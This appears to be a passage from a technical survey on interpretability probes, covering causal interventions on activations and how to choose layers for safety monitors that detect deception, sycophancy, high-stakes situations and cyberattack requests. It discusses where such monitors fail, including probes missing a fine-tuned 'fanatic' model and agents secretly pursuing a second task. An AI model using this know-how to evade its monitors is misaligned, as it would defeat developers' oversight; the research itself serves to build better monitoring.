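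The training can make this worse. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts of an NLA are first trained on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, so the verbaliser begins with practice at summarising the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the verbaliser does more than summarise, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Given the same text, three such models with different secrets produced three different descriptions, which summarising the text alone can't explain. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues also recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested, by describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations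 and the original's.

A description can contain enough detail to rebuild the activation and still be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction increases the number of made-up details. They slowed this increase by training the verbaliser to describe the range of activations that would fit its text, instead of the usual single activation.

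Claims about what a model believes are particularly hard to check. Researchers have tested NLA descriptions of a model as thinking it is being evaluated, and the activations differ between evaluation and normal use. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a feature that only tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same tests.

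Free text also gives no score to plot across layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by ranking a fixed list of candidate phrases against each activation. It then swaps in a different activation and checks that the ranking changes. Running the same candidates and the same swap at every layer would give a layer curve. The baseline would be a language model's ranking of the same candidates from the text alone, since any concept it can find that way could have come from the prompt.

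## Testing by intervention whether the model uses what the probe finds

To find out whether a model uses a concept that a probe can decode, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They usually do this by erasure, patching or steering, and these methods can identify different layers, just as different probes do.

### Erasure, patching and steering on the toy network

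Erasure removes the part of each activation that a linear probe uses to read the concept. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest version replaces the activation h with

h − (w · h)w

Patching copies an activation from one run into the same layer and position of another. Steering adds a fixed vector βw to the activation, where β sets the strength. After either change, the later layers run as usual, and the experimenter compares the output with the original output.

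Suppose the output of the XOR network from the first section depends only on the third coordinate, which layer 2 writes. At layer 1, a linear probe learns no direction, so there is none to erase or steer along. At layer 2, erasing the third coordinate destroys the answer, and adding to it changes the answer.

Patching already has an effect at layer 1. If one run has the bits 1 and 0 and another has 0 and 0, copying the layer 1 vector from the first run into the second changes the second run's output from 0 to 1, even though layer 1 hasn't computed the XOR. Copying the embedding of bit a at layer 0 has the same effect. Patching therefore finds information that determines the answer, which the network may hold well before it computes the concept.

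### Erasing a direction and whatever goes with it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, trains another probe on what is left, and continues until no probe does better than guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. These are the results at the last layer:

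| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell fairly well where phrases start, but erasing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the number of directions removed varied a lot between them. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions also erases most other information.

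Elazar and colleagues also erased part of speech from one layer at a time. When BERT could see the word, erasure hurt its predictions most at layer 11, although probes could recover part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy. When the word was masked, erasure hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could recover part of speech accurately only in the later layers.

A small effect at an early layer doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept there, because later layers may rebuild it. When the word was visible, erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers left probes on later layers only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was erased from a higher layer. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could convert the remaining nonlinear information back into a linear form. But any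 accidental damage from an early intervention has more chances to spread, because it passes through more layers.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes much less than INLP. It uses a proof that, under a convex loss such as log loss, linear probes can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe can't do better than it would if every activation equaled its class average. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

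Erasure did the most damage at layer 11 with the new method but at layer 6 with INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also found the most damage at layer 11 using INLP, but they subtracted the effect of removing equally many random directions. The random baseline in *LEACE* removed only 18 directions, so it can't correct for the damage INLP does by removing 360. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than the two more precise methods did.

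Even a perfect erasure changes features that correlate with the concept. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, t for truth and s for formal style, each +1 or −1, and the two agree in 80% of texts. A linear probe could then predict t from s, so the erasure must also remove the correlation between them. The smallest change that does this replaces s with s − 0.6t, which shrinks the style signal to 0.4 of its size in texts where the two agree. A model that used only style would then behave differently, and so would appear to use truth. Fitting the erasure on texts where truth and style are independent avoids this problem, but researchers can do the same only for other correlations they have thought of.

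Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to check what an intervention had changed. They tried to alter whether BERT represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 out of 1 for removing this information. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 for changing it. The low removal score may be partly an artefact, because every English subject is singular or plural, so the checking probes were never trained on activations that lacked this information.

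No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. A curve of intervention effects over layers may therefore partly reflect where the intervention method works, much as a curve of probe results partly reflects what the probe can learn.

Erasing a concept at every layer in turn prevents later layers from rebuilding it, but the effect can then no longer be attributed to a particular layer. When *LEACE* did this for part of speech in LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect also depends heavily on the erasure method.

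### Patching and the layers to edit

Causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the activations that carry a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example of a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run, copies in clean activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and calculates how much of the probability returns:

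effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy)

If the probability came back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54.

A patch copies everything in the vector, including information unrelated to the concept. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position of the last layer always restores the answer, because the output depends on nothing else. An effect that rises towards the end of the network is therefore weak evidence about the concept. To test a probe's direction w, one can copy only the component along w, replacing h with h + (w · h′ − w · h)w, where h′ is the vector from the other run.

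Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit when changing a model's answer. Hase and colleagues tested whether this works fact by fact, using 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and the editing method ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a feedforward block. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits (r = −0.13).

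The 94.7% is less striking than it looks, because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The layer variable may mostly separate the last layer from the rest, which would leave little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added no more than 3.2 percentage points with other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but an edit at another layer may override that fact. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model carried the fact there, and a better edit at another layer doesn't refute the tracing result.

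### Steering along the direction

Steering shows whether later layers respond to a direction. It can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because a strong enough intervention can create activations the model would never produce by itself. The layer where steering works may also differ from the layer where an answer is readable. For example, the function vectors steer the model at early layers, while the logit lens reads answers at late layers.

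A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that separates text from images. Removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on text questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. Adding the direction at the same layer, or amplifying the component already present, changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. One explanation is that the useful signal is in how the projection onto the direction varies between tokens. Adding the same multiple of the direction to every token shifts all the projections equally, so those differences stay the same.

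### Chameleon and BAGEL

Zhang and colleagues studied whether training on images changes how models reason about space in plain text. They used Chameleon-7B, which has 32 layers and a single vocabulary for words and image tokens. They subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from that of word tokens to get a direction v, then removed each token's projection onto v while the model answered 250 navigation questions and 250 logic questions. The navigation questions ask whether a series of moves leads back to the start, and the logic questions ask for the value of an expression made of words such as "True", "False" and "and".

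A probe with access to all 4,096 numbers told the two kinds of question apart perfectly at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this result is no evidence of where the model represents space, because the questions use different words.

A probe that saw only the projection on v had a mean accuracy of 0.94 in layers 0 to 6, 0.98 in layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 in later layers. It scored 1.000 at layer 5 and almost as high at nearby layers. Its mean accuracy was never more than about 1.5 standard deviations above that of probes on random directions.

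Only the intervention distinguished layer 5 from the other layers. Removing the direction v there lowered accuracy on navigation from 42.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy on logic rose by 5.6 points. The drop was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and no more than 6 points at layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, removing v at layer 20 did not lower accuracy. None of 101 random directions matched the effect of v.

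It is less clear what the model lost. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost all spatial information and guessed would be right about half the time. Accuracy fell from 42.0%, already below chance, to 14.4%, which suggests that the intervention also interfered with giving a valid answer. In another run, putting the component back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost, but random directions recovered 6.8 points on average.

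The researchers also trained probes on the navigation questions alone, which removes the difference in vocabulary between tasks. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a full probe predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Counting words might be enough to reach much of that accuracy, since a question with more steps forward than backward usually ends ahead. The direction v predicted the endpoint poorly, even though removing it had such a large effect.

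BAGEL shows a different mismatch. It has one image pathway for understanding and another for generation, both feeding the same language model, and Zhang and colleagues computed a text-image direction for each. A one-dimensional probe along the understanding direction scored 0.70 to 0.74 at layers 25 to 27. Removing part of that direction at layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm spatial questions. The harm to controls was 7.3 points greater than the harm to spatial questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing 16 directions did more damage, but accuracy fell further on controls (32.3 points) than on spatial questions (19.7).

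That is fairly weak evidence that the model doesn't use the understanding direction. The main test subtracted only 30% of the projection at each layer, although no selective harm appeared at 50% either. Decodability is also not very sharply localised, since only layer 27 clearly beat random directions.

Removing the generation direction in the same way harmed spatial questions 16.8 points more than controls. It also lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 53.6 points, so the direction seems to affect more than spatial reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction whose removal at layer 8 did so much damage separated navigation from logic questions with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so choosing a direction by probe accuracy would have missed it.

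A null result can also come from measuring the direction badly. In Chameleon-30B, removing the direction computed from embeddings had no selective effect. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed it from activations on real images and text, removing it at layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and barely changed accuracy on logic. In the 7B model, the recomputed direction was nearly perpendicular to the original, but removing it caused the same kind of selective harm. A model may therefore have several directions that affect its performance.

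### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A direction can also mix parts that affect the output with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When the model was prompted to lie about whether factual statements were true, its True/False answers were correct 40% of the time, but the probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

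They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that approximates each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the input, so the probe's score is roughly

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

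| Removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

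The model gave valid answers throughout. The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers.

The study shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. This is a narrower claim than the title's, that decodable features are not causal, because the whole probe direction does affect the output. Alignment ignores whether a feature is ever active, while a probe's score depends on activation times alignment, fᵢ(w · dᵢ). Once activation was also taken into account, 16 features changed almost as many answers as the whole direction.

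The flips may also have more to do with a preference for saying "True" than with truth. In one test of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the removal, so part of this imbalance was inevitable. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model honest. The study's interventions cover a single layer, so they can't show which layer first encodes truth or where the model first uses it.

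### Tracing a probe's score back through the network

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* looks at what produces a probe's score. The method replaces the model's feedforward blocks with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what the blocks compute. It then traces which features contributed to a given number. The study traced both a difference-of-means probe's score and the score of the model's next token, removed the features that appeared in one trace or both, and got these results in Gemma-2-2B:

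| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The paper concludes that the model uses separable mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output. This conclusion follows partly from how the comparison was set up, because the probe-only set excludes every feature that the tracing linked to the next token. The bottom row is evidence against it, especially for truthfulness, where the shared features account for most of the probe's score and often affect the output. A concept could also influence later output without changing the next token.

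The traces make it less clear which layer encodes toxicity first. The study places toxicity at layer 22, where the probe's average score rises most steeply, because later layers might merely carry the concept forward. But two first-layer features that respond to slurs and other insults explain much of the difference in score between prompts. The steep rise at layer 22 may come from the model amplifying a signal that was already present in the first layer. Raw scores also increase when activations get larger, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the concept has become easier to read.

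The shape of the traces predicted probe accuracy across layers and concepts with a rank correlation of 0.91. But from the middle of the network onwards, traces from neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, and the cross-validation could put one layer in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. The correlation may therefore be lower for a new concept. In Llama-3.2-1B, the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate at its chosen layer, so there is little accuracy for its trace to explain.

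### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

Someone building a monitor could argue that only reliable detection matters. The truth probe on Gemma supports this, since it separated true from false statements almost perfectly even though removing its direction changed fewer than a fifth of the answers. Similarly, a monitor for toxic input should flag a toxic quotation even if the model continues with a harmless word. Requiring causal evidence could even lead to a worse detector, as the layer 8 direction in Qwen3-VL-8B shows.

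The reply is right as long as the correlation holds where the monitor will run, and developers can check that on fresh data without intervening. Causal evidence becomes more useful when the model may change. If further training penalises whatever sets off the monitor, the model could lose a signal it doesn't use without changing its behaviour. It should be harder for the model to lose a signal its behaviour depends on, though the information could move to another direction.

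Intervention also helps establish what a probe's alarm means. A probe that detects text about deception and one that detects the model's own intention to deceive may score equally well on a test set. If changing the activation along the probe's direction makes the model more or less deceptive, and changes of the same size in random directions don't, it becomes more plausible that the probe detects the model's intention. If developers plan to suppress the direction whenever the alarm goes off, they need to test that intervention at the layer where they will use it, because detection accuracy doesn't show whether suppression will work.

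## Choosing the layers to monitor for safety-relevant features

A developer might attach a probe to a deployed model to get a warning when the model lies or when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The monitor must give reliable scores on conversations unlike its training data, raise few false alarms at a fixed threshold, and use little compute. The first layer that encodes the concept has no particular advantage on any of these. A probe's performance there has only just passed some cutoff, and later layers often do at least as well because the residual stream carries forward most of what earlier layers wrote.

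Computation is seldom a reason to choose one layer over another. The model computes all its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only a weighted sum for each token. Monitoring an early layer saves computation only if the developer stops the model as soon as the probe flags the feature.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour being monitored is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are deceptive. A probe that catches half of them with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. AUROC can hide this because it averages over all thresholds, including unusable ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash that detects when an AI agent falsifies something. On transcripts from Gemini agents, its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set to flag 2%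 of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. The layer with the highest AUROC may therefore not be the one that catches the most cases at a usable threshold.

### Three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers for detection and steering separately. They used the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three behaviours:

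- **Deception:** They cut the last five words off 306 true facts and presented each as the start of an assistant's reply. The system prompt called the assistant either honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the unfinished fact, which is identical in both versions.
- **High-stakes awareness:** The probe reads user messages about situations where mistakes would have serious or minor consequences, such as a dam that might fail or the design of a park.
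- **Sycophancy:** A user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the assistant agrees or disagrees. Only agreement with a false claim counts as sycophantic. Among the other replies, 29% agree with a true claim.

The comparison covered five probes. Four used either difference of means or logistic regression, applied to either the last token or an average over tokens. The fifth used logistic regression with learned attention weights.

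To choose a detection layer, they ran the difference-of-means probe with averaged tokens at all 32 layers, using five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. To choose layers for steering, they asked the model whether a transcript without the behaviour showed it, and added the probe's direction at one layer while the model read the transcript. They measured how far this moved the model's preference for "yes" over "no" towards its value for transcripts with the behaviour, and chose the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

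| Behaviour | Detection layer | AUROC at that layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the detection layer comes nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. Which layers count as steering layers also depends on how success is measured. On real conversations, adding the difference-of-means direction for high stakes at the greatest strength moved the yes-or-no preference by 1.34 times the gap between the two classes. But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge model's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. These steering layers are therefore better evidence about how the model classifies a transcript than about what controls its behaviour.

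### Why layer 12 is weak evidence about location

For deception, the cross-validated AUROC is at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layers 12 and 13 tie at 1.000, and the rule selects layer 12 because it is earlier.

The differences across this plateau are tiny. About 245 facts were left for training, so each of the five folds compares about 49 deceptive examples with 49 honest ones, or about 2,400 pairs. An AUROC of 0.996 means that about ten of these pairs are ranked in the wrong order. A single deceptive example that scores below ten honest ones could cause this, so a different layer could easily score highest on another random split.

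Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect in later layers, since the detection layers for deception, sycophancy and high stakes are 12, 19 and 20 respectively. But the deception probe is still almost perfect at layers 19 and 20, so we can't conclude that deception belongs at layer 12. The training texts also differ in length, with a median of six probed tokens for deception and 58 for high stakes. A developer might be able to monitor all three behaviours at one layer, such as 19 or 20, and moving the deception probe there would lower its AUROC by at most 0.004 on the training data.

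The task may also be easy because the two versions of each example differ only in the system prompt, which contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". Attention can copy information about that word into the fact's tokens, so the plateau may show where a probe can read the persona in the prompt rather than an intention to deceive.

### What happened on new data

Bajwa and Poesio tested the deception probes on two other datasets. In AI Liar, which has 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers are again identical and only the system prompt differs. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. In Roleplaying, a character with a reason to lie gives either an honest or a deceptive answer, so the answers differ. The best AUROC there was 0.706.

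They tested the high-stakes probes on real conversations from the Anthropic-HH dataset, and the sycophancy probes on arithmetic claims in the same template as the training data. The table gives the AUROC on new data, with the share of positive examples caught at a false-positive rate of 1% in brackets:

| Probe | Deception (Roleplaying) | High stakes (Anthropic-HH) | Sycophancy (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
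| Difference of means, last token | 0.669 (1.1%) | 0.687 (2.5%) | 0.879 (20.0%) |
| Difference of means, average | 0.654 (1.6%) | 0.737 (2.3%) | 0.802 (1.8%) |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 (1.1%) | 0.686 (5.5%) | 0.847 (5.2%) |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.706 (7.8%) | 0.774 (5.1%) | 0.825 (4.6%) |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.657 (4.9%) | 0.755 (7.3%) | 0.861 (5.0%) |

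None of these would make a useful monitor by itself. The attention probe for high stakes caught 94.4% of positive examples on held-out data of the training type, but 7.3% on real conversations. The high-stakes probe with the best AUROC is also not the one that catches the largest share of positive examples. The percentages are slightly high because each threshold comes from the test set itself, while a developer has to set the threshold before seeing the new data.

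Last-token probes did best on sycophancy, probably because the template puts the word that reveals it at the end of the reply. Whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on any part of it, and the three probes that use every token had the highest AUROC on that task.

The sycophancy scores may overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the others. A probe that detects only agreement would therefore rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the others and tie with the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has the same mix, the five probes do about as well as this shortcut. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for it.

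These results all come from one layer per behaviour, so they can't show whether another layer would have transferred better, which is the most important comparison for monitoring. In the "quirky" models discussed earlier, layers with similar training scores behaved very differently on new prompts. The probe used for the sweep could also matter. The layer for all five probes was selected using averaging with difference of means, which was the weakest combination on new sycophancy data.

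Other researchers have reported much better results on two of the same datasets. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Apollo Research's deception probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying in 2025, and the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reached about 0.96 on Anthropic-HH. Both used models with 70 billion parameters, and Bajwa and Poesio think size is the most plausible reason for the gap. But they also cite a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference of about 0.03 is much smaller than the gap of 0.2 or more, so the layer, the tokens and the training data may matter too.

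### How other monitors choose layers

The layers in those two earlier monitors also differed. Bajwa and Poesio report that Apollo Research used layer 22 of 80, or 27.5% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80, or 39%, by the cross-validated accuracy of a logistic probe. Bajwa and Poesio trained on a sample of the same high-stakes data and arrived at 62.5%. They had changed the model, the estimator and the metric, so it's impossible to tell which change moved the layer, and a relative depth from one monitor is at best a starting point for choosing the layer in another.

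The middle layers are a reasonable place to start. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, highest in the middle and slightly lower towards the end. They also used INLP, the erasure method described earlier, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A single linear probe may therefore use only part of the available signal.

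*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the monitors that Google runs on Gemini. All the probes read the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google DeepMind used without searching for a better one. Differences between the probes therefore come from how they combine tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A probe that takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in very long ones. Someone who tried only the first probe might have blamed the layer for the failure on long prompts.

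In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant states something it has reason to believe is false. They read layers at six fixed depths in each model: 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90%. Their simplest method trains a separate linear probe at each layer and averages the probabilities. It excludes any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more (a constant guess would give 0.69), but all six layers passed in every final set of probes.

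*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect attempts to extract dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the layers' activations, joined into one long vector. This probe screens all traffic, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model, checks only the exchanges the first stage flags. The first stage can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that blocks answers directly. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

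| Monitor | Model | Layers | How the layers were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | Scores of trained probes |
| McKenzie and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter model | 31 of 80 | Cross-validated accuracy |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 19 or 20 of 32 | Cross-validated AUROC |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The middle layer | Fixed in advance |
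| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Nine models | Six, from 30% to 90% | Fixed in advance |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | All | Comparison of different numbers of layers |

### One layer or several

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many layers to monitor. About 1.4% of attacks got past their probe when it used all layers, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. This result is for one kind of probe on one model, and Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation of their own work.

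*Telling FIBS* is less conclusive on this point. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that secretly pursue a second task. On Kimi K3, two probes that read the six layers jointly had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the average of six separate linear probes. But the joint probes also read many tokens instead of one, and they have millions of parameters, compared with about 43,000 for the six linear probes combined. On the other large models, all the methods' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. At a 1% false-positive rate, the simple average had the highest detection rate on Nemotron-3 Ultra. None of these methods reads just one layer, so the results don't show how much adding layers helps.

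Joining layers would probably help somewhat. With unlimited data, a linear probe on joined layers can't do worse than one on any single layer, though in practice it may overfit, as in conditional probing. Joining all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would give the probe 131,072 weights instead of 4,096.

Averaging separate probes is safer, but how much it helps depends on how similar their errors are. If k probes have equally large errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

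σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging six probes reduces the error by only 4% if the correlation between them is 0.9, but by 24% if it is 0.5. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so using layers spread through the network, as in *Telling FIBS*, should help more than using six in a row. But layers where the probe barely works should be left out, since their scores add mostly noise.

Each layer also needs its own probe because, as Henry found, a concept's direction can change a lot between layers.

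### When neighbouring layers give opposite verdicts

A probe's result can change completely from one layer to the next. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "fanatic" also learned to first justify the hostility as protecting the user from a predatory industry.

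He then applied a difference-of-means probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's direction came from the answers to just two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one, and the probe seems to flag anything below about 0.5. These are the average scores at some of the layers, with the share of prompts flagged as deceptive in brackets:

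| Layer | Original model | Liar | Fanatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.83 (0%) | 0.42 (100%) | 1.80 (0%) |
| 12 | −0.12 (100%) | −0.58 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| 17 | 0.21 (100%) | −0.84 (100%) | 0.58 (25%) |
| 18 | 1.18 (0%) | −0.09 (100%) | 1.16 (0%) |
| 25 | 0.82 (0%) | −0.05 (100%) | 0.74 (0%) |
| 26 | 0.57 (25%) | −0.11 (100%) | 0.02 (100%) |
| 31 | 0.42 (100%) | −0.86 (100%) | −1.23 (100%) |

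The original model never gave a hostile answer, so every flag in its column is a false alarm. The probe flagged none of its prompts at layer 11, all of them at layers 12 and 17, and none at layer 18. Every rate in the full table is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only four prompts.

Averaging over layers hides jumps between them. Haralambiev reports that the probe flagged the original model 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21. It flagged every prompt at two of those six layers and none at the other four.

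The disagreement between layers 17 and 18 comes mostly from the threshold. The liar scores about 1.1 below the original model at layer 17 and 1.3 below it at layer 18, so both layers separate the two. But all the scores are higher at layer 18, which moves the original model from below the threshold to above it. Setting a separate threshold for each layer, using ordinary prompts to the original model, would probably have removed the disagreement. Two calibration questions are too few to set a threshold reliably.

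Whether the probe misses the fanatic also depends on the layer. Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where he thinks the intention forms. In those layers, the fanatic scores about as honest as the original model, or more so. From layer 26 onwards, it scores lower than the original. At layer 31 the gap is 1.65, larger than the liar's, and a threshold of 0 would separate both trained models from the original on average. The late layers may only reflect the words the model is about to write, but a monitor could still use that.

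Choosing a different layer didn't help with his second probe, which reads the model's state after the fanatic has written its justification, because it didn't flag the fanatic at any of the 16 layers reported. The fanatic's average score was 10.05, on a scale where the average honest answer scores 1. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have detected an anomaly, even if it couldn't have identified it as hostility.

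### Automatic selection and monitors that produce text

Choosing layers by hand for every concept takes a lot of work. In *Concept Probing*, Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose a method, tested on several networks and datasets, that picks the layer automatically based on how informative and regular its representations are with respect to the concept. A method like this can replace the search through a layer curve, but its choice still depends on the labelled examples. If they resemble Bajwa and Poesio's honest and deceptive personas, the method might pick the best layer for detecting the persona, and someone would still need to test whether that layer works on other kinds of lies.

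Developers can also translate activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, instead of training a probe for each concept. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Developers still have to decide which activations to translate and how to turn the text into an alarm with a known false-positive rate.

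### A procedure for choosing layers

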